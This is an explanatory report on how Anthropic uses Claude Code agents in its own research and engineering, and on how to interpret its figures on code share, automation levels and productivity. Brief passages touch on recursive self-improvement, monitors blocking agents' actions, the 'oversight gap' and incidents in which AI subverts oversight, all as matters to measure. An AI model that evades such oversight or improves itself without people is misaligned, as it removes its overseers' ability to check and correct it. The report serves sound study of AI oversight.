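# Anthropic's use of Claude to speed its own research and engineering

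## What are Claude Code and the feedback loop it might drive?

Claude Code is a program that lets Claude, an AI model many people know as a chatbot, do software work on its own. The San Francisco company Anthropic develops and sells Claude. Programmers at other companies pay to use Claude Code, and Anthropic's staff use it to build the next versions of Claude. This in-house use could drive a feedback loop in AI development, in which a model helps its makers build a better model sooner, and the better model then helps them more.

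Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela founded Anthropic in 2021 with other former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. According to Built In's *Anthropic*, the founders had left OpenAI the year before because they doubted its commitment to safety. They made Anthropic a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* describes that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The company wants its systems to be reliable, steerable and interpretable, meaning that people can find out why a system acts as it does. Developing AI quickly can conflict with that purpose. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Amodei urged the whole industry in September 2026 to slow the improvement of its models,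 while his own company's models were improving faster than before.

### From a prompt to a merged change

A language model by itself only produces text. Claude Code surrounds the model with tools, so its output can open a file, change it, run a command or search the web. The result of each action goes back to the model as new input. Programmers call this layer a harness. The model and harness together make an agent, a system that takes many actions in a row towards a goal without a human prompt for each step.

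In an invented example, a web shop prints the wrong date on its invoices, and two of the project's tests (short programs that check whether the code works correctly) fail. An engineer types "fix the failing tests". Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how the agent handles this request. It runs the tests to see which ones fail, reads the error messages, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits the faulty lines and runs the tests again. If a test still fails, the agent uses the new error message to try again. The engineer can interrupt at any time. Depending on the settings, she approves each edit and command herself or leaves most approvals to an automatic check that blocks risky actions.

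At this point the repair exists only in her working copy. When she asks, the agent commits the change, which records it in the project's history, and she proposes it to her team. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer then checks the proposal for bugs and security flaws, according to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay on its use of its own models. People also review code, and they have trouble keeping up with the volume. A change that passes review joins the shared codebase and becomes merged code, which is what most of Anthropic's published figures count. The engineer picked the problem but typed none of the code. She still has to judge the result, because the agent stops when the model rates the task as complete, as Anthropic's *Loop engineering* explains, and the model can be wrong.

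In Anthropic's first two years, its employees wrote code by hand. From 2023 they could ask a chatbot for short pieces of code, but they had to copy everything between the chatbot and their project and run the code themselves.

With Claude Code, programmers no longer had to carry code between the model and their files. Anthropic released it on 24 February 2025 as a limited research preview, an early version for a restricted group of users, together with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) noted the same day that the tool was new in being able to modify files and execute commands, so it could run tests on its own code and try again. In its announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, Anthropic wrote that the tool had already become indispensable to its own team, and that in early testing it finished in one pass some tasks that take a person 45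 minutes or more. Both are a vendor's claims about a new product, though heavy use inside the company since then bears out the first.

By 2026 agents were handing work to other agents. A model can only take into account a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a large job doesn't fit in it. So a main agent can start a subagent, which usually begins with an empty window, does part of the job and sends back a summary. Anthropic describes agents delegating hours of work this way. The task a person hands over at once has grown from a few lines of code to roughly an afternoon's work, and the person sees less of how it gets done.

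### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. To build one, a company gathers and cleans data, including text, code and, increasingly, practice tasks whose answers a computer can check. Its researchers test ideas in small experiments. The company then commits to a large training run, in which thousands of chips adjust the model's internal numbers over weeks or months. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks, and staff test the result before release.

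All of this draws on engineering, research decisions, data and compute (the processing capacity for training and running models and experiments). A coding agent affects some of these much more than others.

Claude Code is strongest at engineering, which Anthropic says includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. An agent can do a large part of each. Anthropic describes research as deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. An agent can build and run an experiment that somebody else has specified, but Anthropic concedes that Claude still lags well behind skilled people in choosing the goals.

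An agent can't produce chips, but it can rewrite programs to use them more efficiently, which is like having somewhat more of them. It also reduces the human effort each experiment takes, so researchers want to run more experiments, and each one uses compute. An agent can help with data by writing programs that collect and filter text or generate practice tasks, but it can't supply information that nobody has yet recorded. Writing code faster also doesn't shorten a training run that needs two months of chip time.

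### The loop and its second route

The feedback loop has four steps:

1. Anthropic trains a better model and gives it to its staff through Claude Code.
2. The staff get through their engineering and their experiments faster.
3. Faster work brings the next model sooner, or makes it better than it would otherwise have been by the same date.
4. This still better model goes to the staff in turn, and the round begins again.

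There is little dispute that such a loop exists at Anthropic, but people disagree about how strong it is, because some of the benefit can be lost at every step. A better model may save time on work that wasn't delaying anything, and faster staff may end up waiting for chips. Each improvement may also be harder to find than the last, in which case the loop speeds up progress for a while and then fades. If the gains instead grow with each round, progress keeps accelerating. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* cites economic models in which automating AI research compresses many years of progress, at the current rate, into months. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI systems can do and what risks follow.

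The most extreme form of this feedback loop is recursive self-improvement, where an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic writes that it has not reached that point and that doing so is not inevitable. The current loop depends on people. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff told METR in the autumn of 2026 that research advances mainly with AI as an assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

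A better model also helps fund the next one. A better coding agent attracts more customers, and their payments buy more compute. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) calculated that the combined revenue of the frontier companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time of writing. Anthropic, growing about tenfold a year, raised the average. Investors' money can also buy compute, and in early November 2026 Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public for the first time.

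This route would work even if Claude Code saved Anthropic's researchers no time. One drawback is that chips serving customers cannot train models at the same time. Besides money, the product gives Anthropic information. Anthropic said at the launch that it wanted to learn how developers use Claude for coding in order to improve later models.

Faster improvement in Anthropic's models therefore does not by itself show which route is responsible. METR investigated and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That counts against sales as the explanation for the recent speed-up, but sales could still contribute in the years ahead, because it takes time to turn new revenue into working data centres.

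### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Reports on Anthropic tend to confuse four measures. The *share of code written by AI* is the fraction of merged lines that a model wrote; Anthropic says its own share was above 80% in May 2026. *Output per engineer* is how much code one engineer merges in a given time, which Anthropic reports has risen eightfold since 2024. The *productivity gain* is how much more a person or team produces with AI than without it. Companies can't observe the same team working both with and without AI over the same period, so they often ask staff to estimate the gain. *Acceleration* is how much faster AI capabilities improve than they did in a stated earlier period. It measures progress in models rather than people's output, and it may have other causes besides AI.

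An invented example shows how much the four can differ. Before coding agents, a researcher spent 10 hours a week writing code and 30 hours choosing experiments, reading results, reviewing colleagues' work and attending meetings. An agent now writes 90% of the lines she merges. She spends 2 hours a week instructing it and checking its work, so she can do her old week's work in 32 hours. In 40 hours she does a quarter more, a productivity gain of 1.25x. The number of lines she merges has tripled, because the agent writes longer code and because small tools that nobody would have bothered to build now take almost no effort.

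Suppose further that all her colleagues work as she does and also get 25% more done. Their experiments must wait for the same chips as before, so research progress rises by only 10%. If research accounts for half of the company's progress, and the other half comes from ever larger training runs, which the agent does not affect, then the company's models improve 5% faster than before, with AI writing 90% of the code.

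The result is small because of the assumptions. If coding had filled 30 of the 40 hours, with the same fivefold saving and chips to spare, the productivity gain would have been 2.5 and the acceleration 1.75. The share of code would still have been 90%, so it is nearly useless as a guide to the other numbers.

Output per engineer is a little more informative, but Anthropic itself calls lines of code an imperfect measure and considers its eightfold figure almost certainly an overstatement of the real productivity gain. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, discussed the figure in a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write. He presents his conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. The discussion there includes a limiting case. If coding took up half of working time before AI, every piece of useful work needs coding and non-coding effort in fixed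 proportion, and nobody writes code to no purpose, then even instant coding could at most double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means that at least one of these assumptions fails at Anthropic. A possible reason is that, by the company's own account, staff use Claude for exploratory tools and long-postponed clean-up that would not otherwise have happened. Such work has some value, but presumably less per line than the work people used to prioritize.

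Anthropic publishes some figures on this in system cards, the reports that a developer issues with a new model on its capabilities, tests and risks. Measuring acceleration also requires a way to compare models' capabilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI.

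The closest outside examination is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after about eleven weeks with internal data and interviews. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, but it acknowledges on its *Featured Research* page that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. Anthropic was allowed to redact confidential information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

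METR's findings include a real case similar to the invented example. In informal Slack polls, staff with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people had answered with little effort. But even accurate answers would have described only individual productivity, which can rise across a company without its models improving faster in the same proportion.

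## How much of Anthropic's work does Claude do?

Anthropic has measured its staff's use of Claude in three ways. It surveyed engineers and researchers in August 2025, it counts the lines of code that Claude writes, and in September 2026 it published an index of how far Claude has taken over its AI research and development (AI R&D). These measures don't show how much more people get done or how fast the models improve. According to the latest figures, Claude writes more than four fifths of the code that Anthropic merges. It leads about a quarter of the company's AI R&D under human supervision, and people closely direct most of the rest.

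### What staff and their transcripts showed in 2025

The earliest detailed figures come from *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), published on 2 December 2025. In August 2025, Anthropic researchers surveyed 132 colleagues, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 transcripts of Claude Code sessions. On average, respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work and had used it in 28% a year earlier.

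It's unclear what counts as using Claude in one's work. An engineer who spends a morning on a bug and asks Claude one question could count the whole morning or only two minutes of it. Respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* chose one of five bands, such as 20–40%, for the share of their work that had involved "Claude/other AI tools" 12 months before, so their answers also covered other companies' products. An average based on the midpoints of these bands can be wrong by up to ten percentage points in either direction, and respondents also had to remember how they had worked a year earlier.

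Of the 132 survey respondents, 68 answered posts on Slack, the messaging service the company uses, and 64 answered direct messages sent to 207 people. Anthropic acknowledges that people with strong views on Claude may have been more likely to reply. The form also asked for names, and some respondents may not have wanted to tell their employer that its product was of little use to them. Use very probably rose a lot during that year, but the reported levels are rough.

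In August 2025, Claude took part in most of the respondents' work, but more than half of them said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of it. Some may have taken "fully delegate" to mean that the work needs no checking, and others that it needs a light check. In the interviews, engineers said they handed over tasks whose results were easy to verify, throwaway code and boring chores. They kept high-level design for themselves, along with decisions that required knowledge of the organisation. One engineer didn't usually use Claude for tasks that would take less than ten minutes. Another did some jobs personally because explaining how the team's code worked would have taken too long.

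Staff also estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude. Such work raises Claude's share without replacing any work people were already doing. If a researcher does ten tasks by hand and then adds ten small ones that are worth doing only with Claude, the share of her tasks that involve Claude rises from zero to half, though she still does the original ten herself.

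Anthropic compared session transcripts, which don't depend on anyone's memory, from February and August 2025. It counted tool calls, which are single actions such as editing a file or running a command. The longest run of tool calls without human input in each transcript rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, while the number of messages from the person fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The tasks also became harder, rising from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale where 5 means weeks or months of expert work.

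Anthropic concludes that its engineers were giving Claude more complex work with less oversight. That is the most natural reading, but habits could account for part of the change, since someone who opens a new session for every task sends fewer messages in each one. A run of 21 actions can also include several failed attempts.

Staff also changed what they used Claude Code for. Sessions for building new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9% of the total, and those for planning or designing code rose from 1.0% to 9.9%. Because of the way Anthropic sampled the transcripts, these figures show only how the mix of tasks changed. If people had stopped asking Claude Code to explain code, the share of every other task would have gone up.

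The pre-training team matters most for the pace of AI progress. It runs the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text. In August 2025, 54.6% of the team's Claude Code sessions were mainly for building new features, and much of that work was running extra experiments. The security team most often used the tool to understand existing code (48.9%), and non-technical staff most often used it to fix errors (51.5%). Anthropic assigned each session to a single main task for this comparison but could count a session under several tasks for the trend over time, so the 54.6% here and the 36.9% in the trend are not directly comparable.

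Extra experiments are a fairly direct way to improve a model, more so than the charts and small conveniences in some of the other work. But the transcripts don't show how many of the experiments led to an improvement.

Studies that look only at Claude Code sessions can't measure what share of all work Claude does, because the sessions leave out tasks people do without AI. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a researcher who examined sessions from seven of METR's technical staff pointed out this omission.

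### Who wrote the code

Before Claude Code was released in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged. In January 2026, a company spokesperson put Claude's share of Anthropic's code at 70 to 90%, probably an estimate given the wide range. For May 2026, Anthropic reports a measured share of more than 80%.

The May figure of "more than 80%" is the percentage of lines merged into production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The remainder includes any of Claude's lines that the attribution system misses, as well as code that other programs generate automatically. The share that people typed by hand could therefore be much smaller than the nearly 20% that remains.

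Output per engineer has risen eightfold since 2024, so if Claude wrote 80% of the code, the remaining 20% would equal 1.6 times an engineer's whole output in 2024. People are unlikely to have typed more code than before while Claude was writing most of it, and one employee said in spring 2026 that they had written no code for about five months. Either Claude's true share is well above 80%, or the volume of automatically generated code has also grown a great deal. For an engineer's handwritten code to have fallen to half its 2024 level, people would have to account for only about 6% of merged lines. This calculation is rough because it combines a figure for the typical engineer with one for the whole company.

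Anthropic's leaders have said publicly that Claude writes 90% or more of the company's code. Their estimate includes scripts and experimental code that may never be merged into the shared codebase, so it can be right even if Claude's share of merged code is lower. Suppose a team merges 1,000 lines of code in a week, of which Claude wrote 820, and also produces 1,000 lines of scripts for experiments, of which Claude wrote 980. Claude's share is 82% of the merged code and 90% of all the code.

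News reports mixed the two counts. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* are about the same essay. The narrower count is more reliable because Anthropic measured it, but the broader one is arguably more relevant to AI research, since researchers write a lot of code for a single experiment and then abandon it.

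Outsiders will soon learn very little from the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes. That share can't go above 100%, however much more Claude does. An engineer who dictates every function and one who types a single sentence in the morning and returns in the evening can both report that Claude wrote all their code, because the share doesn't measure who directed the work.

### How the R&D Automation Index works

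Anthropic's newest measure takes account of who directs the work. It uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026). O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks, which economists use to study automation. Its descriptions are too vague for tracking AI research. For example, one task listed for computer scientists is analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything they do. Epoch AI's researchers therefore compiled their own list of more than sixty tasks at a frontier AI company, such as watching a training run and restoring it when something goes wrong. They rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far they thought current AI automates it.

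The table explains the levels using an invented example, in which a researcher has to deal with a drop in a new model's test score. The last column gives Anthropic's results for August 2026.

| Level | Who does what | Example | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | AI adds nothing | She finds the cause alone | AL0 to AL2 together: under 10% |
| AL1 | AI is occasionally handy, for instance for looking something up | She asks Claude what a setting means | |
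| AL2 (assists) | AI speeds up parts of the task; the person mostly drives and reviews everything | Claude draws the charts and she makes the diagnosis | |
| AL3 (collaborates) | AI does large chunks under close direction; the person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | She names three possible causes, Claude tests each, and she decides what to try next | Between 64% and 74% |
| AL4 (leads) | AI does most of the task from a high-level request; the person supervises, corrects and approves | She asks why the score fell; Claude finds the cause and prepares a repair, which she approves | 26% |
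| AL5 (autonomous) | AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement | Claude notices the drop, finds the cause and repairs it | None |

Anthropic published the index on 17 September 2026 in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes it as a prototype. Anthropic built it in several steps:

1. Each week in July 2026, it sampled 20% of its staff and extracted their model-development tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents. This yielded about 15,000 tasks.
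2. It sorted the tasks into a tree with 542 nodes. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, 378 of these nodes are narrow task types and the others are broader groups.
3. A Claude agent acting as researcher investigated how staff carry out these tasks and how much of the work AI does.
4. A separate Claude model, acting as judge, assigned an automation level.
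5. Anthropic kept the list of tasks fixed, so that it could compare one month with another.

In February 2026, less than 1% of the work was at AL4. By August, 26% was at AL4, as Raj reported in *AI is now building AI*, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

AL3 is by far the most common level in the table, although the 26% made the headlines. In most of Anthropic's AI R&D, a person still makes the decisions and fits the results together. Staff likewise told METR in the autumn that AI was mainly an assistant in their research. AL4 also involves more human work than some of the coverage suggests, because people still choose the task, correct the agent when it goes wrong and approve the result. Ghaffary's headline, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, could give the impression that they have handed over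 that quarter of the work entirely.

### What a fixed list of tasks can show

The index uses a fixed list of tasks, much as statisticians measure inflation by pricing the same basket of goods every month, so that a change in the total reflects prices and not new shopping habits. Likewise, Anthropic's staff can't have raised the index just by moving to tasks that suit Claude. It rose because they now do the same kinds of task differently or because the judge rates those tasks differently.

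However, the list describes the work of July 2026, and Anthropic had to reconstruct the figures for earlier months. The chart in Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, goes back to August 2025. Some tasks on the July list may hardly have existed then, because nobody would have done them without agents, so their early ratings would describe work that few people were doing.

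The choice of records could bias the index in both directions. Anthropic started from samples of its staff, so a job that agents run with nobody involved is less likely to appear in the records, which may be part of why nothing reached AL5. People also leave little written trace when they think about what to try next or settle a question over lunch, and Anthropic says Claude is weakest at this sort of judgment. If the records miss much of it, the index overstates how far AI has taken over the work as a whole.

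A fixed list of tasks also becomes outdated. When agents take over a task, people find other things to do, such as checking the agents' results. Chan, Padarath and colleagues expect in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) that human work could shift towards this kind of checking. An index that never adds the new tasks could approach 100% while everyone at the company is still busy and needed.

The index could also stay below 100% after AI has stopped needing people for research, if it still includes tasks that only human researchers need done. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise the main findings. Human researchers need such memos, but AI systems may have other ways of passing on results. Anthropic can update the task list to avoid both problems, but then it can't compare the index cleanly with earlier months.

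Even a perfect list would not show which tasks matter most. If Claude led a quarter of the tasks, its effect on the next model could be small if they were all routine repairs, or very large if they included finding better ways to train models. The index is therefore a poor basis for estimating productivity or acceleration.

### Can Claude judge its own share?

The ratings require judgment, and Epoch AI's researchers call their own "quite subjective". Anthropic checked its judge by having staff rate tasks too. The judge chose exactly the same level as staff in 59% of cases, while two staff members agreed with each other in 35%.

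The comparison favours the judge, which at least doesn't seem more erratic than a human rater. But raters will often agree exactly by chance when most tasks fall on one level. Two raters who each assigned levels at random, with 66% of tasks at AL3, 26% at AL4 and 8% at AL2, would agree on 51% of them. If the tasks in Anthropic's check had a similar mix, 59% agreement is only slightly better than chance.

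The 35% is perhaps the more informative number. Staff using the same scale often disagreed about how much of the work AI was doing. They agreed with each other less often than the random raters would, so they must have used the scale in different ways or spread their ratings more widely.

The measured share at AL4 depends heavily on where the judge draws the line between AL3 and AL4. At AL3 the AI does large chunks of the task under close direction, and at AL4 it does most of the task from a high-level request. Many real tasks must fall between the two. If the judge mistakenly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, the true share at AL4 would be about 19% instead of 26%. If it mistakenly rated AL4 tasks as AL3, the true share would be higher.

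The rise since February is more convincing than the exact level. A judge that consistently scored too high would have inflated the February figure too, and that figure was below 1%. For error to explain most of the rise, the judge's scores would have had to become more inflated over time. This is possible, because staff probably wrote about agents more often in August than in February, and a model reading their messages could have mistaken frequent mentions of agents for evidence that agents were leading the work. But the error would have to be very large to account for 25 points in six months.

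Using Claude as both researcher and judge is also a problem because the judge depends on what the Claude researcher has found. If the researcher overlooks an engineer who steered the work in conversation, the judge cannot correct the omission. In METR's transcript study, the author validated a model judge on only 34 known cases and warned that it might not work as well on others. Anthropic would make its index more credible by letting outsiders rate a random sample of the same tasks from the original records.

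### What 30,000 agents amount to

Anthropic also published a count of its agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, according to Raj. The company-wide total could be higher, since staff also use other platforms.

These 30,000 agents are not equivalent to 30,000 additional employees. If a main agent divides a job among ten subagents, a single request from an engineer may add eleven to a count of running agents. Staff also deliberately start several agents on the same problem. In the 2025 study, a researcher described running many copies of Claude at once to explore different approaches. That can be sensible, but people will discard most of the attempts.

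Agents probably also spend a lot of their time waiting. For its safety monitoring, Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions from August. If those were all the decisions made by 30,000 agents running continuously that month, each agent made about one every 80 seconds. A model can often choose its next action within seconds, so the agents may have spent much of the remaining time waiting for tests and experiments to finish. The count is good evidence that Anthropic uses agents on a very large scale, but it doesn't measure how much useful work they produce.

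### Which measures are still missing

Outsiders know these figures mostly because Anthropic decided to release them. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI R&D depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

In March 2026, half a year before Anthropic published its index, Chan and colleagues at GovAI, an organisation that studies AI governance, proposed metrics for companies to track how far they automate AI R&D and whether people can still oversee it. They define the *oversight gap* as the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could narrow this gap if it gives researchers more time and better tools for checking. It could widen the gap if agents produce more code and experiments than people can review, or if people lose the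 detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

The paper argues that no single metric is enough. For instance, if a company used AI for more of its high-stakes decisions and people also found more defects in the AI's work, the combination would be more worrying than either trend alone. The table compares eleven of the paper's metrics with what Anthropic disclosed in its 2025 study, its June 2026 essay and its September post.

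| Metric proposed by Chan and colleagues | Published by Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Tests of AI on R&D tasks | Yes |
| Staff surveys on productivity | Yes |
| Distribution of compute | In part: the share for safety work in one week of July 2026 |
| Incidents in which AI subverts oversight | In part: how often a monitor blocked agents' actions |
| Retrospective checks on how well oversight works | In part: a test of automated code review on past bugs |
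| Randomised trials comparing people and AI | No |
| How researchers divide their time | No |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | No |
| Number of researchers | No |
| Share of R&D spending that goes to capital | No |
| Lists of what AI systems have permission to do | No |

Anthropic ran its automated Claude reviewer on past changes to its code and found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website. This is evidence that the reviewer can help, but it doesn't show how many of Claude's own mistakes now get past both the reviewer and the staff.

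Of the missing metrics, a record of how researchers divide their time would probably help most in interpreting the published figures. Anthropic said in 2025 that it could not tell from its data where the saved time went. It could have gone into new experiments, checking Claude's output or shorter working days. Chan and colleagues suggest time-tracking software, which they consider somewhat harder to introduce than a count of researchers.

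Figures on spending would also help, because they would come from the company's accounts and would not depend on a model's rating or the impressions of staff. If Anthropic were replacing researchers' work with AI, one would expect compute to take up a growing share of its R&D budget and salaries a shrinking share. Such a shift would not prove automation, because larger training runs also increase spending on compute.

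Companies have understandable reasons to keep some of this private, since detailed figures on compute and staffing would help competitors and time records concern individuals' privacy. Chan and colleagues therefore propose that companies could share sensitive metrics only with auditors or governments, which might then publish industry-wide totals.

Ghaffary reported that Anthropic intends to publish its own metrics regularly and to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access to systems and data comparable to that of employees. On 5 November 2026, co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

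## How much faster do Anthropic's staff say they are, and can they be believed?

In August 2025, Anthropic's engineers and researchers estimated that Claude let them get 50% more done. By March 2026, the typical estimate from the research teams was that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. Staff are probably right that Claude speeds them up, and that it helps more than it did in 2025. Their estimates of the size of the gain are less reliable. When METR compared estimates by programmers elsewhere with recorded working times, the programmers were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

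The table lists Anthropic's main figures. The productivity gains are people's own estimates. The other figures measure output per engineer, which can rise more than useful work does.

| Figure | Period | Who or what it covers | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% more done | August 2024, recalled a year later | 132 engineers and researchers, average | Productivity gain |
| 50% more done | August 2025 | The same 132 people, average | Productivity gain |
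| 67% more merged pull requests per engineer per day | When Anthropic adopted Claude Code | Engineering organisation | Output per engineer |
| About 4x as much output | March 2026 | 130 employees in research teams, median | Productivity gain |
| 8x as many merged lines per engineer per day | Second quarter of 2026, against 2024 | Everyone who contributes code | Output per engineer |

### The 50% gain of August 2025

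For its 2025 study, Anthropic asked respondents, "How does Claude currently affect your productivity?" They chose one of eight answers, from getting less done than before to getting more than 100% more done in the same time. Most of the answers in between were bands 20 points wide. The top answer has no upper limit, so the average depends on what number the analysts assigned to it. According to Anthropic, 14% of respondents, or about 18 people, chose that answer. Counting each of them as a 200% gain instead of 110% would raise the average by almost 13 percentage points.

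Respondents also compared the present with "before", which could mean before Claude existed or before they started using it heavily. The earlier figure of 20% relies on their memories of August 2024, when some respondents may not yet have joined the company.

The 50% gain may include work that respondents would not otherwise have done. They used Claude in 59% of their work and thought 27% of that part would not have happened without it, so about 16% of all their work was extra. If their total output rose by 50%, the work they would have done anyway rose by only about 26%. This estimate is rough because it combines averages and treats a share of work as a share of output. The extra tools and repairs also had some value, so based on these answers, the useful gain is between 26% and 50%.

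For most kinds of task, staff reported spending a little less time on average and producing considerably more. But some people spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude, usually because they had to clean up its code or work out what it did. A few were glad to spend the time, since Claude helped them persist with jobs they would previously have abandoned. Gains were smallest in design and planning.

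The respondents gave their names and were not a random sample, and Anthropic concedes that they may have exaggerated Claude's benefits. The 50% average is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

Anthropic regards its count of pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code, as rough corroboration of the survey's 50% figure. The number merged per engineer per day rose by 67% when the company adopted Claude Code across its engineering organisation.

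The pull request count at least doesn't depend on memory or a wish to please. But there was no comparison group of engineers who continued without Claude Code, so other changes at the company could have contributed to the increase. Pull requests also vary in size, and an engineer who sends three small changes instead of one large one triples her count without doing more work. Anthropic classified 8.6% of Claude Code tasks as "papercut fixes", small repairs and conveniences that people usually put off, and these can add many pull requests for little effort.

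### What eight times as many lines is worth

Anthropic gives two baselines for the eightfold rise in merged lines. The introduction to its essay compares current output with 2021–2025, while the main text compares the second quarter of 2026 with 2024. The multiple can't be exactly eight for both, because output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and rose during 2025. The difference is probably modest. Kwa (2026) puts output in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.5 times the pre-2025 level. Even if output had been that high for all of 2025, the rise over the 2021–2025 average would be about sixfold, counting each year equally.

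The essay attributes the eightfold rise to the "typical engineer", but as Kwa points out, the figure is an average, the total code divided by the number of contributors. A few people running many agents could raise it far above what the median engineer achieved. A contributor is anyone who has merged code in the past twelve months. Salespeople who take up coding therefore count too, and they would lower the average unless they wrote more than the engineers.

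Kwa has made the most explicit attempt to turn the lines into a productivity gain. He treats a researcher's output as a combination of code and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. His simplest version uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of working time spent coding before AI, and Kwa sets it at one half. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the amount of other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

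The formula assumes that extra code can compensate, to a moderate degree, for a shortage of other work. Kwa varied that degree, which economists call the elasticity of substitution, and the result hardly changed.

| How well extra code can replace other work | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
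| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| Very well (elasticity 3) | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

Researchers end up producing nearly three times as much whether code is a poor or a good replacement for other research work. If it is a poor replacement, researchers with fast coding tools spend less of the day on code and more on the work that limits their progress. For code output to rise eightfold anyway, each hour of coding must have become far more productive. If code is a good replacement, they code almost all day, and a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough for the eightfold rise.

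This stability is partly luck, because the effect of the elasticity in Kwa's equations nearly cancels out when code has risen by a factor of about 7.4, which happens to be close to eight. The result depends much more on β, which Kwa says he is very unsure about. The same formula gives a gain of 1.9x if coding took up 30% of a researcher's time before AI, and 4.3x if it took up 70%.

A line of code from 2026 may also be worth less than one from 2024, because AI tends to write longer code for the same job. Kwa looked at ten programmers in a 2025 METR trial who had done some tasks with AI and some without, and found that their finished changes were 1.2 to 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 would reduce Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold.

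AI probably also speeds up routine code more than code where a mistake would be serious. Adjusting for this lowers Kwa's estimate from 2.8x to between 2.3x and 2.7x, and also correcting for longer code lowers it to about 2x. Some new code is barely useful. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have used agents to diagram how a project's tasks depend on one another and to redo all of a project's statistics for a single check.

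Kwa's central estimate of the gain from coding agents alone is about 2.5x for researchers at Anthropic. His colleague Nate Rush thinks Kwa reads too much into one metric. Rush suggests that AI's code could be 1.5 times as long as a person's and that about half of it could have very little value. Those discounts would shrink the eightfold rise to about 2.7-fold, and Kwa's simplest formula would then give a gain of only 1.6x. The discounts are guesses, but not extreme ones.

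### What "four times as much" could mean

The March 2026 poll asked about productivity more directly. According to Anthropic's essay, the median respondent estimated producing around four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's newest model, as without any AI. The comparison covered the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway, which should exclude much of the extra work that inflated the 2025 answers, if respondents kept to that condition.

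Anthropic expects the true gain in March was somewhat lower than respondents reported. It suspects that many of them hadn't thought carefully about possible biases or exactly what the question meant. The company still finds it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster than they could without AI.

The figures of 1.5x in August and 4x in March are not directly comparable, because the two surveys asked different questions of different groups. The August figure is an average of banded answers from engineers and researchers, while the March figure is a median from research teams. Comparing them may exaggerate the increase over those seven months, but it could also hide some of it. If a few very high answers raised the August average, the median then was below 1.5x. If engineers gain more than researchers, a mixed group would have reported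 a higher figure in March.

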